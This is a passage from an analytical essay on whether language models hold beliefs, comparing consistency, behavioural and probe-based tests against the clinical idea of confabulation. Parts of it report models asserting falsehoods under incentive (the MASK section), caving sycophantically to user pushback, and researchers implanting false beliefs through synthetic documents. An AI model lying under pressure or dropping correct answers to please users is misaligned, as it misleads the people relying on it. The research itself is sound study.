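*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) uses a measure that is easier to interpret, the chance that two randomly chosen versions of a prompt get the same answer. The table applies both measures to the same sets of ten answers. The last column shows the chance that two of the ten, drawn at random without replacement, are the same.

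| Ten answers | Semantic entropy (nats) | Chance that two answers match |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 1.00 |
| Nine and one | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Six and four | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| All different | 2.30 | 0 |

Neither measure determines how much agreement is enough to count as the counterpart of belief. Ganesh and colleagues call a question consistent if the chance of a match is at least 0.8, and a nine-to-one split only just meets that threshold. They report that their main findings hold at other thresholds, but whether a particular question counts as consistent may still change.

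A small sample also tends to make a model look more settled than it is. Entropy computed from the share of each answer among *n* samples cannot exceed ln *n*. A model that guessed evenly among 365 birthdays would have a true entropy of ln 365, or about 5.90 nats, but the entropy computed from ten samples could not exceed 2.30. DeepSeek-V3's three dates give 1.10, the highest possible value for three samples.

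McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed the bias by comparing small samples with estimates that used 100 samples and the models' own probabilities. Their correction borrows from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen from how many they have seen only once. If *n* samples fall into *k* groups and *f* of those groups contain a single answer, one estimate of the total number of meanings is *kn*/(*n* − *f*). For the nine-to-one split this gives 20/9, or about 2.2, so there may be few meanings left to find. When all the answers differ, the formula divides by zero, so McCabe and colleagues use an estimate based on how similar the answers are.

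### What rewording adds

Resampling changes only the random choice of tokens, so it cannot reveal that an answer depends on the prompt's phrasing or layout. Ganesh and colleagues tested for this dependence in 16 models on eight sets of factual questions, mostly by shuffling the answer options or the worked examples before the question.

One question described a woman who was 28 weeks pregnant and had suspected Lyme disease. Llama3-8B chose different treatments depending on the order of the options. Llama3-8B-Instruct, the post-trained version, chose tetracycline every time, although the drug has known risks in pregnancy. Both models had made the same error on the original prompt, so asking the question only once would not have revealed this difference.

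Average accuracy conceals this kind of instability. On Med-HALT, the set of medical questions that includes this case, Llama2-13B-Chat answered about 35 percent correctly, and its accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point between versions of the prompt. Yet it changed its answer to about 60 percent of the questions in at least one version. Llama3-8B-Instruct was equally accurate but changed its answer to only 31 percent. These figures include every question on which the model deviated even once, so testing more versions can raise them but never lower them.

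Ganesh and colleagues also treat an unstable correct answer as random, because a slightly different prompt would have produced a wrong one. Hirstein's patient who happened to be right about Tuesday is a similar case.

Methods for detecting hallucinations respond more to consistency than to truth. Ganesh and colleagues tested four detection scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. All four scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers, but none did between correct and incorrect ones. The researchers compared group averages, so a score might still help with individual answers, and they did not test the most recent detectors.

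### Two definitions of confabulation

Farquhar and colleagues define confabulations as claims that are wrong and arbitrary, where "arbitrary" means that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes an incorrect one, KRAS G12D, even though its instructions are identical each time.

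"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" excludes from confabulation consistent errors that a model has learned from false training data, "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. These may look the same as confabulations to a user, but they have different causes, and semantic entropy is not designed to detect them.

Semantic entropy does detect many arbitrary errors. Farquhar and colleagues scored each method by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, while a version that measured the spread of exact wordings instead of meanings averaged 0.691. Since the wrong answers included consistent errors, which the method is not meant to catch, it probably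 does better on arbitrary errors alone. The models were from the Llama 2 generation and are now several years old.

Kim and colleagues reserve "confabulation" for unhedged errors that no tested variant corrects. If the model gave the right answer about sotorasib under some other condition, they would call its wrong answer a semantic illusion. They take the name from a puzzle in psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", even though they know that Noah built the ark. Kim and colleagues argue that a model may likewise have the relevant information and fail to use it. They prefer "confabulation" for cases where the information seems to be missing or out of reach, because clinicians use the word for stories that fill gaps in memory.

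The two papers therefore classify some of the most common cases in opposite ways, although Yarin Gal is an author of both. A model that repeats a popular myth under every condition is confabulating according to Kim and colleagues but not according to Farquhar and colleagues. Under both definitions, a model is confabulating if it invents a different false birthday each time and never gives the true one or admits ignorance.

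Any output that Farquhar and colleagues would call a confabulation fails the consistency counterpart of belief, because their definition requires the answer to vary. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the word similarly and takes conflicting answers to indicate "the absence of a stable underlying semantic belief". Hirstein's definition, by contrast, requires the confabulator to believe what she says. Evidence that a model confabulates in Farquhar and colleagues' technical sense is therefore evidence against its confabulating in Hirstein's clinical sense.

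If a model gives the same answer nine times out of ten, the one that differs may be wrong and arbitrary, while the other nine may express something the model believes. Semantic entropy is a measure of the whole set of answers, so it can't show which kind of answer an experimenter has picked.

Kim and colleagues describe confabulation as "consistent incorrectness", but their definition allows the wrong answers to differ, so there may be no single proposition the model could be said to believe. To find out whether there is one, an experimenter would have to group the wrong answers by meaning and compute their entropy separately.

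Some semantic illusions may come closer to the counterpart of belief than confabulations do. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, one model answered correctly on only 17 percent of paraphrases of the median semantic illusion, and the other on 13 percent. If the remaining answers all agreed, each model would have given the same false answer more than four times out of five. That would be far more consistent than inventing a new birthday each time, but only the invented birthdays would count as confabulations.

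### How the labels depend on the conditions

Kim and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions from two public datasets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each question had 30 paraphrases, which they combined with several instructions and five ways of selecting tokens. To check how many paraphrases are needed, they compared the labels from smaller sets of paraphrases with those from all 30.

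With ten paraphrases, agreement was about 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Changing how the model selects tokens also had a limited effect. Under one of the more random settings, Llama's exact wording matched across conditions only 34 percent of the time, but the labels, which record whether an answer is right, wrong or uncertain, matched 85 percent of the time. Matching labels do not show that the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

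Ten paraphrases will still miss some correct answers. If a model has an independent 13 percent chance of answering each paraphrase correctly, it will fail all ten about 25 percent of the time (0.87^10). If the chance is 17 percent, it will fail all ten about 16 percent of the time. The experimenter would then record a confabulation where a longer test would probably have found a semantic illusion. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that adding variants can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so they treat their rate of confabulation as an upper limit on how often the knowledge is out of reach.

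The choice of instructions had a much larger effect. Three asked for the answer alone, for example "Return a concise answer only. No explanation." Under these, 36 percent of errors were confabulations, 62 percent were semantic illusions and 2 percent involved expressed uncertainty. When Kim and colleagues added a fourth instruction, which told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4 percent and expressed uncertainty rose to 32 percent.

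About nine in ten of the confabulations disappeared when the model had permission to decline. The model may have declined only rarely, since one admission of ignorance among all the variants is enough to change the label. Still, the result suggests that many of the original errors were like answers in an exam where students have to write something. The remaining 4 percent are better candidates for belief, because the model asserted a false answer even when it could have declined. An experimenter would still have to check that the false answer was the same each time.

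Kim and colleagues also re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The methods that rely on uncertainty estimates missed 34 percent of confabulations under the answer-only instructions, and 50 percent of those that remained after the model had permission to decline. Detection rates varied widely between methods, so these averages are a rough guide. Under the answer-only instructions, the same methods corrected about 30 percent of the semantic illusions they detected but only about 4 percent of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20 percent of confabulations. The gap in correction is much clearer than the detection results, and it supports using the labels to choose a remedy, whatever they imply about belief.

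Few researchers make these distinctions. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers from five leading conferences that had "hallucination" in the title, and found that 35 percent defined it as a confident error. Another 40 percent counted any factual error, confident or not. Of the 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had. A published rate of "hallucination" may therefore combine stable errors, unstable errors and open admissions of doubt.

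### Consistency without belief

A model may pass a test of repeat consistency for reasons unrelated to belief. The simplest is a temperature of zero. At that setting, a model should keep giving the same date for a birthday even if it assigns that date only slightly more probability than another.

Even this setting does not guarantee identical text. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines traced the variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The order of addition in a language model depends on how many users' requests the server is processing together, and a tiny difference in the result can change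 which token has the highest probability.

When Thinking Machines sent the same request to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, it received 80 different texts. They first diverged at around the 103rd token, so a one-line answer at the start would have been the same every time. After engineers made the calculation independent of how many requests the server processed together, all 1,000 texts were identical. The fix changed only the server's arithmetic, not what the model had learned.

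Post-training can make answers uniform even at higher temperatures. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each TruthfulQA question at a temperature of 1 and grouped similar answers together. The main method, which compared pairs of adjacent words, put all ten answers in one group for 40 percent of the questions. A method based on numerical representations of meaning raised that share to 79 percent.

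Liu compared two versions of Qwen3-14B to isolate the effect of post-training. The version with only pretraining gave uniform answers to 1.0 percent of questions, and the post-trained version to 28.5 percent. A plausible explanation is that post-training taught the model to favour one kind of response, since it is unlikely to have given the model new beliefs about more than a quarter of the questions. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) cites studies that found a similar loss of variety in creative writing and computer code.

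The effect is far from universal. Liu found uniform answers to only 5.5 percent of questions with a post-trained Llama model and 1.0 percent with a Mistral model. A difference in consistency between two models may therefore reflect their developers' training methods more than the models' certainty about the facts. When every answer to a question has the same meaning, semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so it cannot help distinguish errors from correct answers.

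Errors in the training text can also make a model's wrong answers consistent. Ganesh and colleagues found that most errors on TruthfulQA persisted across versions of the prompt, while errors on Med-HALT were much more often random. They attribute this to TruthfulQA being built around myths and misconceptions that are widespread on the web. A model that has learned to predict text containing a myth will repeat the myth under many wordings of the question.

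This does not show that the model lacks a belief, since people also acquire false beliefs from claims they often hear. But it creates a different problem for the substitution. A person who repeats a popular myth is usually making an ordinary mistake, which Hirstein's other conditions exclude. The proposed counterparts of belief and confidence do not exclude such mistakes, so they would count the myth as a confabulation, although it is not one in the clinical sense. They would also exclude the invented birthdays, which look much more like one.

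The way models learn false claims gives some reason to doubt that they assess the claims first. Researchers can train a false fact into a model with artificial documents that treat the fact as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) finds that this works best when the documents are consistent and state the fact directly, and that realism matters much less. Attributing the documents to well-known institutions, or removing every sign of credibility, makes little difference. A careful reader would give more weight to a credible source, but a system that learns which words follow which can learn a repeated claim from any source. This is only weak evidence against belief, because people are not always careful readers either.

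Common myths may not explain most consistent errors either. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer 16 times, once at temperature zero and 15 times at 0.5. Only 9.6 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's consistent errors were also consistent errors for Llama3.1-70B. We would expect more overlap if both models had absorbed the same myths from the web, although the larger Llama model probably knew more of the answers, which would also reduce the overlap. Tan and colleagues suggest that a later stage of training may introduce some of these errors, but leave the cause open.

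They also found that inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while the number of consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so consistent errors made up a growing share of the total. Semantic entropy was almost useless for detecting consistent errors, with scores between 0.36 and 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Agreement between samples, which many researchers interpret as confidence, is therefore a poor guide to truth for the errors that the consistency test would count as beliefs.

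Finally, a model may repeat a claim because someone has told it to. Suppose a developer tells the model, in instructions users do not see, that Kalai was born on 3 July and that it must never give another date. A model that follows instructions well will give that date at any temperature and under any rewording, whatever it would have said without them. An experimenter who controls the instructions can check for this by removing them and asking again, but a user cannot.

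*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a more elaborate version of this. The researchers trained a model to treat any facts in a marked part of its instructions as true. This worked better than giving the facts to an untrained model, but the trained model did not hold to them when a user pushed back over several turns. A model trained directly on the false facts, with 10,000 documents for each, held to them better under this pressure. A test that only repeated the question could easily have missed that difference.

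## Whether models act on their answers and hold to them when challenged

Most theories of belief require more than repetition, so an experimenter testing for belief can also look at a model's decisions, its answers to related questions and its response to pressure. Resisting pressure suggests belief only when the pressure comes without good evidence. A woman who believes that a shop closes at six will not change her mind just because a friend asks whether she is sure, but she should if someone shows her the new opening hours.

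### One number behind many decisions

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder test whether a single number can predict a model's responses to the same case. The number, *z*, lies between 0 and 1 and represents how strongly the model believes something, such as that a patient has kidney disease. Nobody can observe *z* directly, so they infer it from some of the model's responses about the patient and use it to predict the others.

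For a choice between two options, they assume that

logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α_j + β_j logit(z)

Here a_j is the model's response to prompt *j*. For example, a_j = 1 means that the model recommends screening the patient. The logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of its odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The data determine α_j and β_j for each prompt, and β_j must be positive, so a stronger belief can only make the model more likely to recommend screening.

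Suppose the model is prompted to recommend screening if the chance of disease is at least 20 percent, and the fitted values are α = 4.16 and β = 3. The probability that the model recommends screening is then 0.08 if *z* is 0.1, 0.50 if *z* is 0.2 and 0.83 if *z* is 0.3. A model that followed the instruction more strictly would have a larger β, and its probability of recommending screening would rise more steeply around *z* = 0.2.

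The test requires the formula to be simple. With a flexible enough formula, one number could encode any behaviour, and successful prediction would then be little evidence of belief.

Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, the models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. Other cases came from games of Werewolf, in which players try to identify who is secretly a werewolf. The rest described social science experiments, and the models had to forecast the results.

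Each case came with 16 prompts. Three were questions about how likely something was, and 13 called for a decision. Twelve of the decision prompts expressed the same four thresholds in three ways. For example, a threshold of 20 percent was expressed as a figure, as a statement that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one, and as a bet that won four points if the patient was sick and lost one if not. Someone who maximises expected value would make the same decision in all three versions.

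After fitting the formula, Smolin and Wilder tested it on cases they had set aside. They inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often a prediction correctly ranks two cases to which the model responded differently, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 for highly capable models and much lower for less capable ones. Adding a second hidden number did not improve them.

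For the strongest models, the predictions stayed accurate even when the fitting had excluded both the domain and the way of stating the threshold. Weaker models were more sensitive to presentation, and often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to take an equivalent decision. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in the comparison, showed almost none of this sensitivity.

These results are good evidence that capable models act as if they have degrees of belief, because the 16 prompts called for different kinds of response and the predictions could easily have failed. Repeating a question could not have shown this. An interpretationist, who counts a system as a believer if beliefs explain its behaviour well, can take the results as evidence of belief itself.

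Other theories require more. A spreadsheet that calculated a patient's risk from age and blood pressure, then compared it with various thresholds, would also pass, but few people would say it believed the patient was ill. The prompts contained the facts of each case and asked for reasoning before the answer, so a model could have worked out the risk anew each time without forming a lasting opinion of the patient. Confabulation usually concerns something the speaker claims to know already, so a model could do very well on the kidney cases and still have no belief about Adam Kalai's birthday.

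A further experiment suggests that some of the apparent beliefs form while the model reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases in each domain, and asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Two conversations with the same model can therefore reach different opinions, so an experimenter should compare a decision with a probability from the same conversation.

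### Whether the probabilities fit together

A stricter test is whether a model's degrees of belief obey the rules of probability. Suppose someone is 70 percent sure that it will rain tomorrow and 60 percent sure that it will stay dry. By her own estimates, she should be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.30 and gets back exactly one dollar whatever the weather.

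*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) looked for this kind of inconsistency in two systems: Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. Each of 160 passages could have one of three labels. The researchers asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not. This gave 480 pairs of probabilities, and each pair should have added up to one.

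Jev's pairs missed by 0.064 on average. Qwen's missed by 0.293 when the researchers used the probability of the first word of its answer, and by 0.122 when it wrote out its probabilities. Under the first-word method, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. A model could repeat both denials every time someone asked, and so pass a test of repeat consistency without having a coherent opinion.

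The gap between Qwen's two results also shows that some of the incoherence comes from the method of measurement. Modest incoherence does not rule out belief, because people's probabilities for three or more competing possibilities also tend to add up to more than one. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. Perfect coherence would not establish belief either, since a short computer program can make two numbers add up to one.

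### How stable a belief is among other beliefs

A model may hold two beliefs equally strongly when each is considered alone, but one may depend on the model ignoring something else it finds plausible. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that is equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway. Its belief about Oslo is more fragile because it also thinks Oslo might be in Sweden.

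Their measure adapts an idea from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, for whom a stable belief stays probable on the supposition of anything else the believer does not reject. They define the graded stability of a belief P as

γ(P) = (number of statements x in X with Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements in X)

X contains the other statements that the model believes or has suspended judgement about. Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and *t* is the threshold a probability must exceed to count as belief.

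Suppose *t* is 0.5 and X contains four statements. If the probability that Paris is in France stays at 0.9 given each of them, the stability of that belief is 4/4, or 1. If the probability that Oslo is in Norway stays at 0.9 given three of them but drops to 0.2 given "Oslo is in Sweden", its stability is 3/4, or 0.75.

Dies and colleagues estimate these probabilities with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, rather than by asking the model. They train the probes to sort statements into true, false and neither. To estimate Pr(P | x), they apply a similar probe to a sentence of the form "Given x, P". A "belief" in this study is therefore a statement that a probe classifies as true, and the accuracy of the scores depends on the accuracy of the probes.

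One study tested 12 models with between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, all released in 2024 or early 2025. The statements concerned the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. Some were about invented things, such as the city of Norminsk, on which a model ought to suspend judgement. Typical stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for definitions. A statement's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability.

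The measure weights every statement in X equally, even irrelevant ones. Few statements about other cities bear on where Oslo is, so a sensible believer's stability on city locations should be very close to 1. Much of the shortfall probably comes from unrelated sentences disturbing the probe's reading, which is a different kind of fragility from the conflict in the Oslo example.

Dies and colleagues tested whether stability predicts behaviour by pairing beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true, then objected three times with remarks such as "I'm not convinced." After each objection they measured how far the probability of the model's original answer had moved. The probability moved more, on average, for the less stable beliefs in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain.

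The direction is fairly consistent, but the effect is small. The median difference was between 0.01 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the 95 percent confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations. The measure also counts movement in either direction, so a model that became more certain when challenged would score the same as one that wavered. Stability may well help a belief hold up in conversation, but these results are not enough to predict whether a model will keep a particular answer.

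### Implanted facts

Researchers can also try to give a model a particular false belief and test how deeply the model holds it. In *Believe It or Not*, Stewart Slocum and colleagues did this with 24 false facts and Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the real figure is about 350°F). They compared three methods: stating the fact persuasively in the model's instructions, editing the stored association directly, and training the model on 40,000 artificial documents in which the fact was true.

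They first tested whether the model used the fact when nobody mentioned it. For the cake example, they asked for code to control a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Models generally relied on the fact if it was in their instructions or if they had been trained on the documents, but direct editing worked poorly.

The researchers then told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. They also had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Models that had the fact only in their instructions often abandoned it. Most of those trained on documents kept it, and some tried to persuade the other model that it was mistaken.

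A model can follow an instruction without believing what it says, much as an employee may carry out a policy she disagrees with, so using a fact isn't enough to show that a model believes it. If Slocum and colleagues had looked only at how models used the facts, instructions and training would have seemed about equally good at producing belief.

Training on documents also had limits. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used the law to solve physics problems but recognised the claim as false when asked to find the errors in a text, so it had only some of the dispositions of a believer. For less absurd claims, giving a model more time to reason did not help it find the error. If it settled on an answer early in its reasoning, it rarely changed it.

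In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger count a response as showing belief only if the model acts on a false fact in its instructions without citing them as the source. Before any further training, Qwen3-8B often went along with the false fact but almost always said it came from the instructions, so only 9 percent of its responses to simple questions counted as belief. After training on documents about 10,000 other false facts, 86 percent did.

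Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for using a fact without naming the source. Its scores rose further, but the researchers warn that they are now harder to trust because the training targeted what they measure. Scores for any behavioural counterpart of belief would become harder to trust in the same way if developers trained for it.

### Facts that much else depends on

An implanted fact is new and little else depends on it, so one might expect a model to hold more firmly to the claim that 2 + 2 = 4. A person who cannot answer a sceptic's argument about arithmetic usually keeps believing in arithmetic and concludes that the argument must be flawed.

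Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models out of five such claims. Besides the sum, these were that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They first stated the opposite, which the model rejected, and then pressed the model for up to 20 turns. Some messages appealed to friendship and trust. Others argued that the model was only repeating its training data and so could not know anything, or used its earlier concessions against it. They offered no evidence about the Earth or the Moon.

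Every model tested eventually gave in. Appeals to friendship and trust were enough for all eight models tested in October 2025. Some of the successors tested in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted those appeals and gave in only to later arguments about knowledge or about their own style of debate. Both groups are now well behind the best models.

Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models did not treat these claims as core beliefs under the conditions of the test. But the test was easy to fail. They ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement even once. They do not report how often either happened. They also did not test less important facts for comparison, so models may still hold to the shape of the Earth much more firmly than to a footballer's birthplace. And they did not put people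 through the same conversations.

It is also unclear whether the models that gave way had changed their opinion or were playing along. After the user asked GPT-4o to trust his judgement over its own, it replied "Then let us walk together on this shared ground" and described ships receding across a flat sea. That reads more like playing along. Sokol and colleagues excluded responses that the model marked as hypothetical, but they acknowledge that the rest could still include pretence that the model did not mark.

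### Assertions that other answers contradict

A model can also say something false because the situation rewards it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says otherwise. One of the facts it uses is that the US poverty rate was 11.4 percent in 2020. If a model had to write a press statement for an official who wanted the rate to look lower, the researchers would compare the figure in the statement with the model's answer to a neutral question.

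They treat the neutral answer as the model's belief only if it is consistent. To check this, they ask for it three times and, for yes-or-no facts, add two indirect questions about related details. If the answers conflict or the model does not know, they record that it has no belief, so nothing it says about the fact can count as a lie. By this test, DeepSeek-V3 would have no belief about the birthday for which it gave three dates.

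Among the ten models with listed rates, the share of the 1,500 scenarios in which a model contradicted its own neutral answer ranged from 27 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are dated, but the method shows how a model can assert a claim plainly while its other answers contradict it. An experimenter who saw only the press statement, even sampled many times, might have attributed the wrong belief to the model.

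Ren and colleagues later asked GPT-4o, outside the role, whether its statement had been true. Its answers agreed with their classification in 83.6 percent of cases. This is some evidence that the false statements did not express the model's view, although GPT-4o could have reached the same verdict by fact-checking its earlier text as it would someone else's.

Calling these statements lies implies an intention to deceive, which the researchers built into the scenarios but did not test for in the model. A model that writes a false press statement might be playing a part, as an actor does. Either way, the statement is poor evidence of what the model believes. The benchmark also cannot show that the neutral answers are beliefs, because it defines them as beliefs. It improves on simply repeating a question by varying the incentives and asking related questions. This method would also expose the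 man with the false alibi if he spoke more freely to a friend than to the police.

### Lack of belief, revision or deference

There are at least three possible explanations when a model changes its answer under challenge: it may never have believed its original answer, it may have revised its belief, or it may have deferred to the user without changing its view. Each explanation predicts different behaviour from the model elsewhere.

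| Explanation | Before the challenge | After the model gives way |
|---|---|---|
| It lacked the belief | Its answers vary, or fit poorly with related answers | Another suggestion easily moves it again |
| It revised the belief | Its answers are settled and it acts on them | It uses the new answer in other tasks, even when the user will not see them |
| It deferred to the user | Its answers are settled and it acts on them | It relies on the old answer elsewhere and returns to it when the pressure ends |

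According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" makes chat models drop a correct answer between 10 and 80 percent of the time, depending on the model and the wording. The paper points out that this rate depends on both the influence of the challenge and how firmly the model held its answer, so the rate alone cannot separate the two.

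Suppose users object four times as often to wrong answers as to right ones, so that an objection is weak evidence of a mistake. Someone who was 90 percent sure of a yes-or-no answer has odds of 9 to 1. After an objection, her odds should fall to 9 to 4, or about 69 percent, and she should keep her answer. Someone who was 60 percent sure should drop to about 27 percent and switch. They respond differently because they started with different levels of confidence, not because either gave the objection more weight or deferred to the user.

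Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, looked for signs of revision in four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. They took questions that a model answered correctly and added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an expert or a reference work than when it was the user's own opinion. They also followed it more often when the source was described as having a better record of accuracy. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's.

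Some prompts stated that the user would see the model's answer, and others that only an independent grader would. The user's mistaken opinion had about the same effect in both cases. If the model were only being polite, we would expect it to go back to its own answer when only the grader would see it. The result therefore favours revision over deliberate deference, though a habit of agreeing learned in training might operate in both cases.

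Models can revise their answers for bad reasons. They followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. They can also resist suggestions unreasonably. In a comparison where half of the suggested answers were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 percent of the time. When the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27 percent of the time, against 98 percent for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 may hold its beliefs more firmly, or it may just respond less to anything in the prompt.

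A challenge can also prompt a model to notice its own mistake. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that when a model has to answer briefly, giving way to the user and correcting an error look like the same tendency to change answers. When the model has room to reason, the two can be distinguished, and self-correction becomes the larger effect of pushback. A believer who reconsidered the question would behave the same way. Some apparent weakness under challenge may therefore come from tests that allow only a one-word reply, such as the true-or-false questions that Dies and colleagues used.

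The false statements in MASK fit deference better, since GPT-4o usually rejected them once the pressure was removed. A model can also flatter or reassure a user without changing its judgement. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes this social accommodation from cases in which the model's judgement shifts.

Models may have little belief in many of their wrong answers to begin with. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, studied 81 questions that the small model Qwen2.5-7B got wrong and still got wrong when asked again. Further requests to answer again corrected two of them, and starting a new conversation corrected none. This persistence could be mistaken for firm commitment, but when the user stated the correct answer without any evidence, the model adopted it between 75 and 95 percent of the time, depending on the wording. It often adopted plausible wrong answers just as uncritically.

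The model abstained on 94 percent of the 81 questions when Tran gave it the option. It also abstained on 62 percent of the questions it had answered correctly both times, so abstaining is only a rough sign that a belief is missing. But a person who was certain of her answer would have no reason to abstain.

Tran also measured the model's confidence in four ways during the same conversations, and the measures disagreed. The model's stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, while the probability it assigned to the words in its answer often rose. A probe's reading rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one. The probability the model gave that its answer was true hardly changed unless the user proposed a wrong alternative. Tran concludes that the four measures cannot all be estimates of a single underlying confidence.

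This seems to conflict with Smolin and Wilder's finding that one number can predict 16 responses. But that finding holds for highly capable models, and small models did much worse on their test too. Smolin and Wilder also compared only written responses, whereas two of Tran's measures come from token probabilities and one from internal activity. A small model's stated confidence may therefore be a poor guide to whether it will keep its answer.

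## Lack of hedging as a sign of certainty

Tran's four measures of a single model's confidence disagreed, so anyone testing Hirstein's certainty condition has to choose which kind of confidence to look for. Treating a lack of hedging as a sign of certainty relies on the evidence that is easiest to collect.

### Five meanings of "confident"

Suppose a model answers that Adam Kalai was born on 3 July. Someone who calls the model confident could mean any of the following:

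- **Felt certainty:** the model has a feeling of being sure, as the psychiatrist in Schnider's clinic presumably had.
- **Credence:** it has a high degree of belief in the date, which would affect what it does as well as what it says.
- **Verbalised confidence:** it answers "95 percent" or "very sure" when someone asks how sure it is.
- **Sampling confidence:** it gives the same date in most repeated samples.
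- **Unhedged wording:** it writes "He was born on 3 July" and not "I think he was born on 3 July".

Hirstein's patients seem to feel certain and to have a high credence in what they say. Nobody has a test for felt certainty in a model, and Keeling and Street doubt that the usual tests would track models' credences even if models had them. That leaves the three kinds of certainty an experimenter can observe. In people too, one of these can occur without the others. A cautious scientist may hedge a claim she would bet heavily on, while a salesman may say something without hedging when he only hopes it is true.

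Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, spell out what it takes to get from samples to a credence. Let *c* be the model's credence that an answer is correct, and *g* the probability that a sampled response gives that answer. The credence concerns the world, while *g* also depends on how the software picks tokens. Inferring one from the other requires an assumption they call sampling faithfulness:

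g(answer, question) = c(answer, question)

for every question and answer, at the temperature of the test. Nothing about sampling guarantees this. In the earlier example with three candidate dates, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised the share of the leading date from 0.40 to 0.47. If the model had a fixed credence in that date, the equation could hold at only one of the two settings.

Matta and colleagues then checked whether different measures behave like probabilities. They drew 16 answers to each of 1,500 factual questions from a Qwen model and asked it how likely each answer was to be right. At most one of several different answers to a question can be right, so their probabilities should add up to no more than one. The probabilities the model stated added up to about six on average, because it rated several incompatible answers in turn as nearly certain. If DeepSeek-V3 behaved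 the same way, it would rate each of the three birthdays it gave as nearly certain.

Sampling confidence avoids this problem, since the shares of different answers always add up to one, but it failed another test. The researchers took questions with two steps, such as where the director of a film was born, and compared the model's confidence before and after telling it the answer to the first step. The extra information should make the question easier, but sampling confidence fell in 31 percent of cases. Some of these falls are due to chance, because 16 samples give only a rough estimate. The rest mean either that the model's credences are incoherent or that sampling does not reveal them, and this test alone cannot show which.

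### Whether the wording matches the samples

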